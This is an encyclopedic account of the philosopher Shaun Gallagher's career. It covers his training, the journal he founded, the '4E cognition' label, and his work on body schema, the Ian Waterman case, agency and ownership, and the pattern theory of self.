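# Shaun Gallagher: the career of a philosopher of phenomenology and embodied cognition

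## Training in philosophy and the years at Canisius College, to 2003

Shaun Gallagher (born 1948) is an American philosopher who brings phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it, into the sciences of the mind. In 2011 he moved to the University of Memphis to take the Lillian and Morrie Moss Chair of Excellence in Philosophy. He still held it in April 2026, when the American Philosophical Association's blog published excerpts from a long interview with him by the philosopher Cliff Sosis, *APA Member Interview* (2026). The University of Memphis page *Shaun Gallagher* lists his research areas as phenomenology and the cognitive sciences, especially embodiment, the self, agency and relations between people, along with hermeneutics and the philosophy of time.

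Gallagher's 1980 doctoral dissertation was already about embodiment and time. His evidence changed much more than these subjects did. He first worked from philosophical texts, but by 2003, when he left Canisius College in Buffalo, New York, he was publishing with neurologists and psychologists.

### Some terms

Phenomenology is the philosophical tradition, begun by Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), that describes experience from the first-person point of view. One of Husserl's main themes was intentionality, the idea that consciousness is always about something. Martin Heidegger, for a time Husserl's assistant, applied the approach to human existence, and Jean-Paul Sartre and Maurice Merleau-Ponty took it up in France. Gallagher told Sosis that phenomenology is hard to define because it "isn't any one thing". Hermeneutics is the philosophy of interpretation and understanding. Its main twentieth-century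 figure, Hans-Georg Gadamer, developed it partly from Heidegger's work.

Embodied cognition is the view that the body, and not only the brain, shapes or helps make up thinking and perceiving. Dove (2021), in *Embodied Cognition*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts it with the older computational picture, in which the nervous system turns a stimulus into symbols, transforms them step by step according to rules, and delivers an output such as a sentence or a three-dimensional view of the room. On that picture, all cognition happens inside the head. Embodied theorists reject or rework this account, and some draw on Merleau-Ponty to do so. Their critics reply that the body may cause or influence thinking without being part of it, and much of the dispute is about that difference.

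Enactivism goes further and holds that a mind is something an organism does by acting in its surroundings, rather than a set of representations in its head. In *The Enactive Mind in the midst of Other People, Institutions, and Technology*, an interview with the Finnish philosophy magazine niin & näin, Gallagher said that the several schools of enactivism all give action a central place. On his account, what needs explaining is brain, body and environment together. Approaches of this kind are collectively called "4E cognition". Closer To Truth's *Gallagher's Embodied Self and Interactive Consciousness* lists the four Es as embodied, embedded, enactive and extended, where "embedded" means that thinking relies on its surroundings and "extended" means that things outside the skin, such as a notebook, can be part of it.

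### From a seminary to a doctorate

Gallagher grew up in Philadelphia, the son of Irish immigrants with very little formal education, and went to Catholic schools. His high-school Latin teacher declared one "philosopher's holiday" every semester and spent it on Augustine and Aquinas. Gallagher applied to Trinity College Dublin because he liked the idea of living there, to Villanova University because he was considering chemical engineering, and to St. Columban's College, a Catholic seminary in Wisconsin, because he was considering the priesthood.

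Gallagher went to the seminary, where philosophy was compulsory as preparation for theology. "They forced me to study philosophy and I loved it," he told Sosis. He gave up the idea of becoming a priest during the 1960s, a period of protests, social work and a fair amount of deliberate rule-breaking for him, but he continued with philosophy and took his BA in it in May 1971. He told Sosis that he was drawn to Sartre's ontology (his theory of what kinds of being there are) and his analysis of bad faith (the ways in which people deceive themselves about their own freedom), rather than to the atheism of writers like Sartre and Camus. Neither the ontology nor the analysis of bad faith resembled what he was reading in Aquinas, Descartes and Kant.

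Before starting a master's degree at Villanova, Gallagher worked for a year as a land surveyor in Wisconsin, spent a summer in Europe with friends, and went home to Philadelphia, where he worked for another year. He also worked for about three years as a private detective at an agency whose work included investigating bank fraud. By his own account he did not solve many cases, but the agency valued him because he could write the reports its clients wanted. He considered getting his own licence and, briefly, going to law school, until he had to testify in court on the bank cases.

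At Villanova, Gallagher had a tuition waiver and kept working to support himself. Thomas Busch taught him Sartre and Merleau-Ponty, and John Caputo taught him Husserl and Heidegger. John Tich gave a course on Nietzsche that was mostly about Heidegger and the Greeks, whom Tich could recite in the original. Gallagher finished the MA in May 1976. In 1992 he and Busch edited a volume on Merleau-Ponty, hermeneutics and postmodernism.

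Gallagher also wrote his first published article at Villanova. It appeared in the journal *Man and World* as *Suggestions towards a revision of Husserl's phenomenology of time-consciousness* (1979). Husserl had asked how anyone can hear a melody when only one note sounds at a time. He answered that each moment of awareness holds on to the note just past (retention), registers the present one, and anticipates the next (protention). Without this structure, a listener would hear a string of separate sounds and no tune. Gallagher remained interested in the problem, and his second book, published in 1998, was about time.

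Gallagher did his doctorate at Bryn Mawr College, outside Philadelphia. His curriculum vitae of 2022 lists two advisers, George L. Kline and José Ferrater Mora. Kline's obituary, *George L. Kline, 1921-2014*, describes him as one of the most eminent elders of Slavic studies. Ferrater Mora was a philosopher from Barcelona who had left Spain after the Civil War and compiled a large dictionary of philosophy. Neither was primarily a phenomenologist, but the external reader, Jacques Taminiaux of Louvain, in Belgium, was a specialist in the field. Gallagher spent 1979–80 as a visiting researcher at Louvain's Institut Supérieur de Philosophie, a sensible choice because Louvain houses Husserl's manuscripts. He also held a $7,000 dissertation fellowship from the Whiting Foundation that year. Bryn Mawr awarded him the PhD in May 1980.

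The dissertation is listed under two titles. Gallagher's curriculum vitae calls it "Embodiment and time-consciousness", but elsewhere it appears as "Lived Body and Time: A Phenomenologically Based Account of Human Nature". The longer version looks more like the wording of a title page, and the shorter may be Gallagher's description of the contents, though this is a guess. The German biography on Gallagher's website describes the subject as the relation between *Leiblichkeit* and the experience of time. *Leiblichkeit* is the condition of having, or being, a lived body, meaning the body as one feels and moves it from within rather than as a doctor examines it. Husserl had analysed time mostly as a structure of consciousness, and Gallagher brought Merleau-Ponty's theme of the lived body to that problem.

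### Gwynedd-Mercy and Canisius

Jobs were scarce. Sosis mentions that Gallagher had eight interviews at the "smoker", the convention reception where American philosophy departments used to meet candidates, and received one offer. His first post was an assistant professorship at Gwynedd-Mercy College in Pennsylvania in 1980–81. He then taught for twenty-two years at Canisius, a Jesuit college in Buffalo. The college promoted him to associate professor in 1986 and to full professor in 1993, and he directed its cognitive science programme from 1996 until he left.

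Gallagher held a teaching post at Canisius, and he has said that he taught far more there than at the university he went to next. He also organised the fourteenth annual conference of the Merleau-Ponty Circle (a society of scholars of that philosopher), held at Canisius in September 1989. He received funding from the Matchette Foundation for a lecture series on French art theory (1989–90) and a conference on interpretation and representation (1995).

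In May 1987, six years into the job, he earned a second master's degree, in economics, from the State University of New York at Buffalo. The degree had little influence on his publications until 2019, when he began to publish with economists on markets and other institutions as parts of people's thinking.

### How a phenomenologist came to experiments

The refereed articles listed in Gallagher's curriculum vitae show the change most clearly. He was the sole author of the nine published between 1979 and 1993. Their subjects include time-consciousness, the lived body, political violence in Ireland, student evaluations of teaching, and the German historians' quarrel of the 1980s over the Nazi past. He lists nineteen for 1995 to 2003, including one translation. Seven of the nineteen were co-written, each with at least one scientist.

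His small grants tell a similar story, with an earlier beginning. Ten awards between 1984 and 2001 came to $29,500 in all.

| Year | Funder | Subject or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Lowery Research Fellowship | Phenomenology of embodiment | $3,000 |
| 1986–87 | Dana Foundation | Phenomenology and science | $2,000 |
| 1989 | Canisius | Hermeneutics and critical theory | $3,000 |
| 1990 | American Council of Learned Societies | Travel to Louvain | $1,500 |
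| 1992 | Canisius | Philosophy of time | $3,500 |
| 1992–93 | Hearst Foundation | Transcripts of the philosopher Gabriel Marcel | $2,000 |
| 1994 | National Endowment for the Humanities | Embodied self-awareness (at Cambridge) | $4,500 |
| 1997 | Canisius | Embodied cognition | $3,000 |
| 2000 | Canisius | Experiments in cognitive science | $3,500 |
| 2001 | Canisius | Neuroscience interviews | $3,500 |

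The title of Gallagher's 1986 grant, "Phenomenology and science", suggests an early interest in connecting the two, and his articles from that year support this. *Hyletic experience and the lived body* (1986) appeared in *Husserl Studies* and stayed within the phenomenological tradition; *hyle* is Husserl's word for the raw sensory material of experience. Another article, on the difference between body image and body schema, appeared in the *Journal of Mind and Behavior*, where psychologists were likely to see it. It clarified a distinction that is useful to experimenters and that researchers had been missing. The body schema is the set of sensory and motor processes that control posture and movement without needing attention, and the body image is a person's perceptions of, beliefs about and attitudes to their own body.

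Gallagher spent most of the next seven years on hermeneutics, politics and education, and wrote a first book that joined hermeneutics and education. His collaborations with scientists began after a visit to the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge, England, later the Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit. His website dates the visit to 1992, and his curriculum vitae to 1994. The later date has better support, because the curriculum vitae also lists a 1994 summer stipend tied to the unit. It also fits the publications. In 1995 he and the neurologist Jonathan Cole published their study of Ian Waterman, a man who had lost the sense of touch and of his own limbs' position from the neck down. In 1996 he published an article with Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist known for experiments on imitation in newborns, which compared Merleau-Ponty's work with recent research on infants.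 If the visit took place in 1992, three years passed before it led to any scientific publication. He may also have gone twice.

In the summer of 1998 he attended an institute on mind, self and psychopathology that the National Endowment for the Humanities funded at Cornell University. He soon began to publish on mental illness. A 2000 article used delusions in schizophrenia to distinguish the feeling that a movement is one's own from the feeling of having caused it. The institute may have prompted this work, though he had already learned from the Waterman study how much a disorder can reveal about ordinary experience.

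Gallagher's reasons for this come partly from within phenomenology, and he has never described any of it as a conversion. He told Sosis that Merleau-Ponty combined phenomenological description with neurology, psychiatry and developmental psychology, and so was doing a kind of cognitive science before the field existed. On this view, a phenomenologist who reads experiments is following one of the tradition's founders. In *Brainstorming*, a book built largely from interviews with scientists and philosophers, Gallagher (2008) adds that Descartes, Newton and Locke were both philosophers and scientists, and that the two pursuits separated only when universities divided into specialised departments. He concludes that philosophers of mind should return to the older, wider practice. The 2001 grant for "neuroscience interviews" was part of the same effort. One of the conversations, with the French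 neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod, appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2002.

A further reason is that, for Gallagher, the lived body and the biological body are the same body seen from two perspectives. He said this in a conversation with the Polish journal *Avant* (Nowakowski, Podgórski and colleagues, 2011, *Interview with Shaun Gallagher*), rejecting the idea that measurements of the biological body can teach nothing about the lived one. A physiologist can record a racing heart, for example, and the person can feel it. If he is right, a theory of embodied experience that ignores physiology leaves out part of its subject. It does not follow that physiology will settle what the experience is like, and he has not claimed that it will.

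In 2003, his last year at Canisius, Gallagher published "Phenomenology and experimental design", which proposed a way for philosophers to contribute to experiments. He later called it front-loading phenomenology. The phenomenologist first sets theories aside and reflects on an experience, such as having one's arm moved by somebody else. This reflection yields a distinction between a movement being mine and my having caused it. An experimenter then builds the distinction into the conditions of a study, which can measure behaviour or brain activity in the usual way. The results may support the distinction or cast doubt on it, and the philosopher then returns to the analysis.

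The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela had proposed a different method, neurophenomenology, in which the experimental subjects themselves learn to describe their experience in a disciplined way. Gallagher admired it and wrote an article with Varela shortly before Varela died in 2001. But small children and patients with delusions can hardly undergo that training, which front-loading does not require. Front-loading does depend a good deal on the philosopher's first description, however, and an experiment designed around a bad distinction may produce tidy data without exposing the mistake.

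By then he was also co-editing a new journal on phenomenology and the cognitive sciences. In 2003 he left Buffalo for the University of Central Florida to become professor of philosophy and cognitive sciences and chair of the philosophy department.

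## Founding and editing a journal, and the name "4E cognition"

Gallagher edited issues of other journals before he ran one himself. He and Jonathan Shear edited four special issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on the self (1997–99). In 2000 he and Stephen Watson edited a double issue on intersubjectivity, or how people experience and understand one another, for a French online review. The journal he went on to run, *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*, began with a colloquium that he and Francisco Varela organised in Paris in June 2000.

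Varela died in May 2001, before the first issue came out. Friends in Paris told Gallagher, who posted a notice on an electronic mailing list for North American philosophers. He told Nowakowski and colleagues that replies came from all over the world and from unexpected fields, including cybernetics, artificial life and literature, and that each writer described Varela as a profound influence on their discipline. He believed the topic they raised most often was autopoiesis, the idea Varela developed with Humberto Maturana that a living thing is a system that continually produces itself.

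### The first issues

Gallagher edited the first issue of *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*, published in 2002, with Natalie Depraz, a French philosopher who had worked closely with Varela. They also wrote its six-page editorial introduction. The journal's present editors say its original aim was to bridge phenomenology and analytic philosophy of mind, the mainstream English-language tradition, which proceeds mainly by analysing concepts and arguments. In the paper directly after the editorial, the Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi did this by comparing what the two traditions say about self-awareness and about the thoughts people express with the word "I". The issue also included an experimental study of Ian Waterman's gestures by Gallagher, Jonathan Cole and the psychologist David McNeill, described in its subtitle as "phenomenologically informed". The journal therefore published laboratory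 work of this kind from the start, alongside philosophers' discussions of whether such work was possible.

Much of the second issue was a memorial to Varela. Its contents, listed in Newsletter of Phenomenology's *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* (2002), include an essay by Depraz on confronting death, a portrait of Varela by the philosopher Renaud Barbaras, and a conclusion by Amy Varela. They also include "Life after Kant", which Varela had written with Andreas Weber, and a paper on neuronal dynamics and conscious experience, the subject of his last years. Two years later the journal devoted another special issue to his programme. In its *Introduction*, Varela's former student Antoine Lutz (2004) presented four essays on whether the neuroscience of consciousness could be grounded in phenomenological philosophy.

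### "Redrawing the map and resetting the time"

Gallagher and Varela wrote *Redrawing the Map and Resetting the Time* a few months before Varela's death. The paper argues that phenomenology can be of central importance to the cognitive sciences and can also learn from them (Gallagher and Varela 2003). It appeared online in a collection on the future of phenomenology, then in a supplement to the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, and the Polish journal *Avant* reprinted it in 2010.

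*Redrawing the Map and Resetting the Time* begins by describing opposition from both sides to combining phenomenology with the science of the mind. Some philosophers of mind, such as Daniel Dennett, dismissed phenomenology because they took it for untrained introspection, in which people look inward and report whatever they seem to find. Many Husserl scholars refused to consider a natural science of the mind.

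The reply to Dennett is that phenomenology is a method for finding the structure of an experience, and people can learn it. In an experiment published in 2002, Lutz, Varela and two colleagues recorded the brain activity of participants familiar with the method while they did a simple visual task. The researchers drew categories from the participants' own descriptions of their state of mind during the task, and found that patterns of synchrony in the brain differed with those states. Without these descriptions, an experimenter would probably have treated the differences as noise. In *Experimenting with phenomenology. Philosophy and Cognitive Science*, Gallagher saw great promise in the approach for certain kinds of experiment, including brain imaging, but expected his own method, front-loading, to apply more widely. In 2011 he said that the only thing he would add to his paper with Varela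 was a mention of front-loading.

The paper takes examples from embodied cognition and intersubjectivity, but its most detailed example concerns time. Gallagher and Varela used Husserl's concepts of retention (holding on to what has just passed) and protention (anticipating what comes next) to explain a symptom of schizophrenia. Some patients report that somebody else has put certain thoughts in their minds. They do not deny that the thoughts occur in their own stream of consciousness, but they have lost the sense of agency, the experience of producing the thoughts.

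According to the paper, anticipation, or protention, normally supplies that experience. Someone thinking something through has a slight sense of where the thought is going. If protention fails, the thought arrives already formed and seems to come from elsewhere. Retention still works, so the person experiences the thought as part of the same stream as the ones before it. Losing protention but not retention would explain why patients can say both that the thought is in their head and that they are not thinking it.

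Gallagher and Varela then proposed a biological basis for this, using a dynamic-systems model that describes how the whole brain changes over time. In Varela's earlier work, widely separated groups of neurons briefly synchronize, then the pattern breaks up and another replaces it. Because this takes time, the experienced present also has some duration. The system's current state depends on the path it has just followed, which corresponds to retention, and makes some next states more likely than others, which corresponds to protention.

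In their introduction to a volume dedicated to Varela, Depraz and Gallagher (2003) report that the work on neural dynamics also changed his phenomenology, leading him to give anticipation a larger part in the experienced present than Husserl had and to tie anticipation to emotion. Husserl's texts only hint at these points.

The account does not fully explain schizophrenia. If patients generally failed to anticipate their thoughts, every thought should seem alien, but they usually complain only of some. Varela's link between anticipation and emotion might help if the failure occurred with thoughts that carry a particular emotional charge, but that would need separate evidence. A failure of anticipation also does not explain why a patient blames one particular person or machine for the thought.

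### Can phenomenology become part of natural science?

The Husserlians' objection is more fundamental than Dennett's. Natural scientists take for granted that there is a world of objects and study how they behave. Husserl suspended that assumption to ask how anything, including the objects of physics, comes to have meaning for someone. If phenomenology became a branch of natural science, it would have to assume what it set out to examine. It might still produce useful descriptions, but on this view it would no longer be phenomenology.

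Gallagher and Varela answered by proposing an exchange in which neither side absorbs the other. Phenomenologists continue to describe experience from the first-person point of view, scientists continue to measure, and each side revises its categories in light of what the other finds. Varela's work on time was meant as an example. He used Husserl's account and the account of brain activity to revise each other, rather than reducing Husserl's structure to brain activity. This is a good answer to the worry that science will replace descriptions of experience with descriptions of neurons. It is a weaker answer to a strict Husserlian, who can accept that the exchange is fruitful and still say that it does not help answer the question about meaning.

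The same dispute came up in a narrower form in the volume dedicated to Varela. José Luis Bermúdez, a philosopher who works on self-consciousness, objected to Merleau-Ponty's claim that one's own body is not an object like others. He argued that if this were true, science could study only the objective body and not the body as lived. He proposed studying proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, because people can describe it from within and a theory of how the brain controls movement can also use it. Gallagher agreed with much of this, including the point that people locate sensations in their own bodies differently from the way they locate things around them. But he defended something close to Merleau-Ponty's claim. He held that people are not ordinarily aware of their own body as an object, because they do not ordinarily have to pick it out from among other things, as they do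 with an object they perceive. This claim is about experience, so it does not prevent physiologists from measuring the body.

Gallagher returned to the matter in "Rethinking nature", a target article (one published together with invited criticism) in the *Australasian Philosophical Review*. It drew fifteen commentaries, and he wrote a reply.

### Two decades with Dan Zahavi

Gallagher's curriculum vitae lists him as editor from 2001, although volume 1 is dated 2002. The most likely reason is that he would have spent part of 2001 finding papers, sending them to referees and preparing them for the press.

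Zahavi probably joined him as co-editor between 2002 and 2005. Zahavi wrote for the first issue, but Depraz and Gallagher signed its editorial. *New Editorial Team at Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*, the handover announcement on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, put both men's service at "over two decades" by June 2025. Taken literally, that means Zahavi had started by mid-2005.

*Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* appears to have roughly doubled in length between 2002 and 2022. The first two issues of 2002 had 82 and 150 pages, and the fourth and last began on page 357. If that last issue was of similar length, the whole volume had between about 430 and 510 pages. By 2022, Gallagher reported five issues and 1,000 pages a year. Springer, the publisher, lists 477,400 downloads for 2024 and an impact factor of 2.0 for 2023, which means that the journal's articles from the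 previous two years were cited about twice each on average that year.

On 1 June 2025, Maxime Doyon of the University of Montreal and Anthony Vincent Fernandez of the University of Southern Denmark took over as editors-in-chief. Gallagher and Zahavi moved to a small advisory board. Two of the associate editors, Julian Kiverstein and Joel Krueger, stayed on, and Anna Bortolan and Marta Jorba joined them. Doyon and Fernandez said they would strengthen the original link between phenomenology and analytic philosophy of mind, and wanted more work from social sciences such as anthropology, sociology and archaeology. They plan to commission special issues in both areas.

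### Where "4E cognition" came from

Writers often credit Gallagher with coining the name "4E cognition". The best evidence linking him to the name comes from a conference he organised in October 2007 at the University of Central Florida, where he was then teaching. The European Science Foundation gave €13,500 to help graduate students attend, and his curriculum vitae gives the grant's title as "Cognition: Embodied, Embedded, Enactive and Extended".

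The label was in print within three years, partly through Gallagher's own journal. In 2010 Richard Menary, a philosopher who works on the extended mind, edited the journal's special issue *4E Cognition*. The contributors included Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two of the best-known critics of the view that thinking extends beyond the brain. Early the next year a blog post, Man Without Qualities' *Extended Mind* (2011), welcomed the "bumper" issue on theses "now collectively known as 4E". The philosopher Mark Rowlands also published *The New Science of the Mind* in 2010. In *Review of Mark Rowland's The New Science of the Mind*, Madary (2011) called "4E" one of the latest labels for cognitive science of this kind.

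Menary himself had doubts about the name "4E cognition". In *Introduction to the special issue on 4E cognition*, Menary (2010) explained that people group the four approaches together because all of them reject, or at least radically rework, the traditional picture of thinking as something that goes on inside an individual. But rejecting the same picture does not make them one theory. Some enactivists, such as Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo, hold that mind is continuous with life. Many defenders of the extended mind are functionalists, for whom a part of a mind is whatever does the right job, whether or not it is alive. These functionalists can count a notebook as part of a mind, but it is hard to see how those enactivists could.

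*The Oxford Handbook of 4E Cognition* (2018) established "4E cognition" as the name of a field. Gallagher edited the book for Oxford University Press with Albert Newen and Leon De Bruin, and wrote its introduction with them. It has 952 pages and 48 chapters in ten parts, including parts on social cognition, emotion, language and learning, evolution and culture, and applications.

Eight years later, two of the three editors, Newen and Gallagher, wrote an encyclopedia article, *4E Cognition* (2026). They acknowledged significant differences among the four approaches but reported that many theorists regard them as a fairly coherent package. One of their examples is a belt with thirty small motors, of which only the one facing north vibrates. In one study, eight of nine participants said after seven weeks of training that they had developed a new sense of space. In another, people who had worn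 the belt for six weeks judged directions and distances in a virtual environment more accurately than people who had never used it. A compass would be expected to improve orientation, but the reports of a new kind of experience are more interesting because the theory that perception depends on learned links between movement and sensation had predicted them. That theory belongs to the enactive approach, so the belt gives much less support to the other three approaches, or to the idea that all four must be accepted or rejected together.

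The same article is the most recent statement about the name by anyone involved. Newen and Gallagher write that the label "originated at academic meetings held in 2006 to 2007", citing Menary and Rowlands, but don't name an inventor. In the abstract of his Indiana University talk *¡Vivan las Revoluciones!*, Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist who worked on related ideas in the 1980s and 1990s, says that the term "was only coined in 2007", but not by whom. If Newen and Gallagher are right that the name was already emerging in 2006, the Florida conference helped to establish it but cannot have been its only source.

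Gallagher's part in spreading the name "4E cognition" is well documented, since he organised the conference, published the special issue in his journal and co-edited the handbook. The claim that he invented the name is much weaker. He called a special issue he edited in 2006–07 "The situated body", and one he edited with Matthew Ratcliffe in 2008 was on "situated cognition", an older name for much the same group of views. He does not seem to have been promoting a new name at the time. In 2026 he had an obvious opportunity to say he had invented it, but he credited a series of meetings instead.

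## The main books and the ideas in them

Gallagher wrote two books before the one that set out his ideas about the body. In *Hermeneutics and Education* (1992) he argued that learning is a form of interpretation, so theorists of interpretation can test their ideas against how people learn. In *The Inordinance of Time* (1998) he returned to Husserl's question of how people experience time, drawing also on cognitive science and recent French philosophy.

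In *How the Body Shapes the Mind* (2005), Gallagher asked which features of experience stay much the same because people have bodies, and what the body contributes before anyone is aware of it. Most of the chapters grew out of earlier papers and fit together rather loosely, as the philosophers Timothy Schroeder (2006) and Joel Smith (2007) complained in otherwise admiring reviews.

### Body schema and body image

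The first half of the book depends on the distinction Gallagher drew in 1986 between body image and body schema. Someone who thinks her legs are too short, or notices in a mirror that she is slouching, is using her body image. She is using her body schema when she reaches for a pencil and her fingers take the right shape without any thought, or when her back muscles tighten so that a handshake does not pull her off balance.

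Researchers had often used "body schema" and "body image" interchangeably. De Vignemont (2009), in *Body schema and body image*, recounts that neurologists used to describe their patients' disorders as disturbances of the body schema, while psychiatrists described theirs as disruptions of the body image, although the disorders had little in common except some connection with the body. The confusion also affects experiments. Some researchers ask patients to point to a part of their own body to test the schema, and others use the same task to test the image. A patient who fails to point to the elbow may be unable to guide a hand to it, or may no longer know which part it is. A single score for "body schema" would not distinguish these problems.

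Gallagher's main evidence for separating body image from body schema is a double dissociation, a pair of cases in which each fails while the other survives. Some kinds of brain damage cause unilateral neglect, in which patients pay no attention to the left side of their body. Many of them still use the left leg quite naturally when they walk, so their schema works on a side that is largely missing from their body image. Ian Waterman is the opposite case, because his schema failed but his body image survived.

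Waterman was nineteen when an illness destroyed the nerves that carry touch and limb position from below his neck. *IW – "the man who lost his body"* (McNeill, Quaeghebeur and Duncan, 2008) describes how he woke after three days unable to sit up, walk or feed himself. He was not paralysed, but he could not control his limbs. His doctors expected him to spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. He taught himself to move again through long practice, planning each movement and watching it as he made it. More than thirty years later his arm movements looked normal, but his walk, which he called "controlled falling", was slightly lumbering.

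Gallagher suggests imagining Waterman's condition by putting both hands under a table, opening one and closing the other. Most people would know what their hands were doing, but Waterman would know only what he had meant them to do.

In Gallagher's description, Waterman has a body image but no body schema, and uses sight and concentration to do what the schema does for other people. Smith and Schroeder both point out that this is not quite accurate, because Waterman also lost part of his body image: the feeling of his body from the inside, which Smith suggests may be the most central part. The case still gives Gallagher considerable support, since Waterman kept his beliefs and feelings about his body, and could still see it, after he lost automatic control.

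### Waterman's gestures

Gallagher told David McNeill's gesture laboratory at the University of Chicago about Waterman and provided a video in which Waterman's gestures looked normal. Waterman could see his hands while being filmed, and McNeill wanted to know what would happen if he could not.

The BBC science programme *Horizon* flew Waterman, Gallagher and Jonathan Cole to Chicago and filmed the experiments, which McNeill and colleagues date to July 1997. A blindfold might have made Waterman fall over, so the laboratory built a tray-like screen that hid his hands but left the room in view. He retold a Tweety and Sylvester cartoon with and without the screen, and chatted with Cole while it was in place.

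When Waterman could not see his hands, he still gestured in time with his speech. Describing a trolley chasing Sylvester, he used one hand for each and moved the trolley hand across exactly as he said "caught". The shapes of his gestures also suited the story, but his hands no longer lined up with each other. When he drew a triangle in the air, its ends did not meet, whereas a student whose hands were also hidden closed one to the millimetre. Waterman also made far fewer gestures that acted out a character's part, such as pushing down a bowling ball.

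Waterman did much worse with practical actions. On a second visit, in April 2002, Cole placed a thermos in one of Waterman's hands and put the other on its cap. A second later the hand on the cap had slipped off and was twisting in mid-air. That test probably came too late for the article on the experiments, which appeared the same year. McNeill and colleagues say that in 1997 they had not realised how important it was to test practical actions without sight, so the original comparison must have relied largely on what they already knew of Waterman's difficulties.

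In *Gesture following deafferentation* (2002), Cole, Gallagher and McNeill concluded that gesture cannot be reduced to practical movement. (Deafferentation is the loss of sensory signals from the body.) When Waterman could not see, he could still gesture but could not open a thermos, so they reasoned that the two actions need different kinds of control. They took gesture to be part of language and followed Merleau-Ponty in holding that language helps people complete a thought, not just report a finished one. McNeill later proposed a dedicated link in the brain between thought, language and the hands.

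Twenty years later, Pouw, Harrison and Dixon (2022) reanalysed the videos in *The importance of visual control and biomechanics*. They used software to track Waterman's hands and head, and measured the time between each gesture's fastest moment and the nearest peak in the pitch of his voice. On average, his gestures and speech were still well synchronised behind the screen, but the timing varied about three times as much, with a standard deviation of 163 milliseconds against 54 when he could see. His gestures also stopped more abruptly, and more forceful ones went with larger movements of his head, where he still has feeling. Pouw and colleagues concluded that he was using these small jolts to his head as feedback, and that no special language-based control was necessary.

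The reanalysis is itself limited, since it concerns one man and only 24 of the 141 gestures came from sessions in which he could see his hands. But it does remove the assumption that Waterman had no information about his gestures. That weakens McNeill's proposal more than Gallagher's broader point, because head movements did not help Waterman with the thermos. Gesturing may have been easier for him partly because it does not need to be as precise, since a hand five centimetres out of place will miss a cap, but a listener can still tell that the trolley caught the cat.

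### The objection to the distinction

De Vignemont mainly objects that the body image has no definition of its own. The term covers both a passing glimpse of one's hand and a lifelong belief about one's height, and may even cover perceptions of other people's bodies. She suspects that the body image is "just whatever is left over" once researchers have described the body schema. Some researchers have therefore divided the body image into a map of where the body's parts are and knowledge of what they are for, and she sees no obvious point at which to stop dividing it.

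Gallagher does not seem to have answered her directly in print, but his definition provides part of an answer. The perceptions, attitudes and beliefs in a body image are all about one's own body, whereas the body schema gets the body moving and is not about it in this way. Metapsychology's *Body Image And Body Schema*, a review of a volume by several researchers, found the contributors consistent on this point. The definition excludes beliefs about other people's bodies, but it does less to show that the glimpse and the lifelong belief belong to the same system, since two mental states can be about the same thing without doing so.

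De Vignemont also denies that consciousness separates the body schema from the body image. Gallagher holds that the schema works below awareness and can never become conscious as such. She replies that people who deliberately imagine a movement are conscious of the body as the schema represents it. Schroeder similarly thought Gallagher was too quick to infer from people's inattention to their posture that they are not conscious of it. De Vignemont accepts that the computations behind a movement remain unconscious, so Gallagher could keep his claim by limiting it to those computations, but he would then have to say much less about what the schema contributes to experience.

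The disagreement continued in *Body Schema and Body Image* (2021), a volume Gallagher edited with Yochai Ataria and Shogo Tanaka. In the opening chapter, *What is the body schema?*, de Vignemont, Pitron and Alsmith (2021) questioned the usual definition of the schema as well. They asked what is specific about a representation of the body "for action" if this means only that it helps to control movement. Gallagher contributed the chapter *Reimagining the body image*.

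### Agency, ownership and the self

In a 2000 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Gallagher used involuntary movements to distinguish the sense of ownership, the feeling that it is your body that is moving, from the sense of agency, the feeling that you are making it move. If somebody pushes you from behind and you stumble forward, you have the sense of ownership without the sense of agency. When you walk across a room on purpose you have both, which makes it easy to mistake them for one experience.

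Gallagher also suggested that the sense of agency and the sense of ownership might depend on different processes. When someone decides to move, the brain sends a command to the muscles, and signals about the movement then come back from the limbs. When someone is pushed, the signals come back even though the brain sent no command. He linked the sense of agency to the processes involved in sending the command, and the sense of ownership largely to the returning signals.

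*How the Body Shapes the Mind* also contains the account of schizophrenia that Gallagher had worked out with Varela. Schroeder objected that this account does not explain why patients disown some thoughts, such as the thought of being a monster, more readily than ordinary ones. Gallagher had pointed out the same weakness in rival theories.

Other critics, among them José Luis Bermúdez, doubt that there is a distinct feeling of ownership. On their view, people feel a pain in a foot and judge that the foot is theirs, and nothing further needs explaining. Gallagher replied that he had never meant an additional feeling. He holds that ownership is intrinsic to bodily experience and appears mostly in action. The remaining dispute is fairly small. They disagree about whether the experience itself already refers to oneself or whether that reference comes only with the judgement.

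Agency and ownership are features of the self at a given moment. In 2013 Gallagher proposed a broader account, the pattern theory of self. He argued that a self is a pattern of many elements, including bodily processes, basic awareness, emotions, relationships, the stories people tell about themselves, possessions, and surroundings. No single element has to be essential, and their balance can change over time in the same person.

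Such a list raises the question of what makes the elements one self. Gallagher and Anya Daly answered in 2018 that the elements affect one another, so the pattern consists of these relations as much as the elements themselves. *The Self and Its Disorders* (2024) applies this idea to psychiatry. Gallagher treats a disorder as a change in the whole pattern. For example, losing the sense of agency may alter someone's emotions and relationships, which may in turn affect the sense of agency. He has used related ideas to discuss solitary confinement. The theory suits conditions that affect many parts of a life at once. Its breadth is also a risk, because almost any symptom will change some element of the pattern. The theory will be useful to clinicians only if it helps them predict which other elements will change.

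### Understanding other people

When Gallagher wrote *How the Body Shapes the Mind*, psychologists and philosophers mostly gave one of two explanations of how people know what others are thinking. According to "theory theory", people use folk psychology to infer what others believe and want. According to simulation theory, they imagine themselves in the other person's position. Gallagher thought that people do these things only occasionally, and that they usually see that someone is angry, or follow a person's gaze to what interests her, and respond.

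He supported this with research on infants. Newborns appear to copy facial expressions, although they have never seen their own faces, and Gallagher inferred that they have a body schema from birth and can connect what they see with what they feel. By about a year, children share attention to objects with other people. Both abilities appear well before children are usually thought to acquire a theory of mind, at about four. Psychologists have since disputed whether newborns imitate, which makes the argument for an innate body schema less secure, but the evidence for shared attention doesn't depend on newborn imitation.

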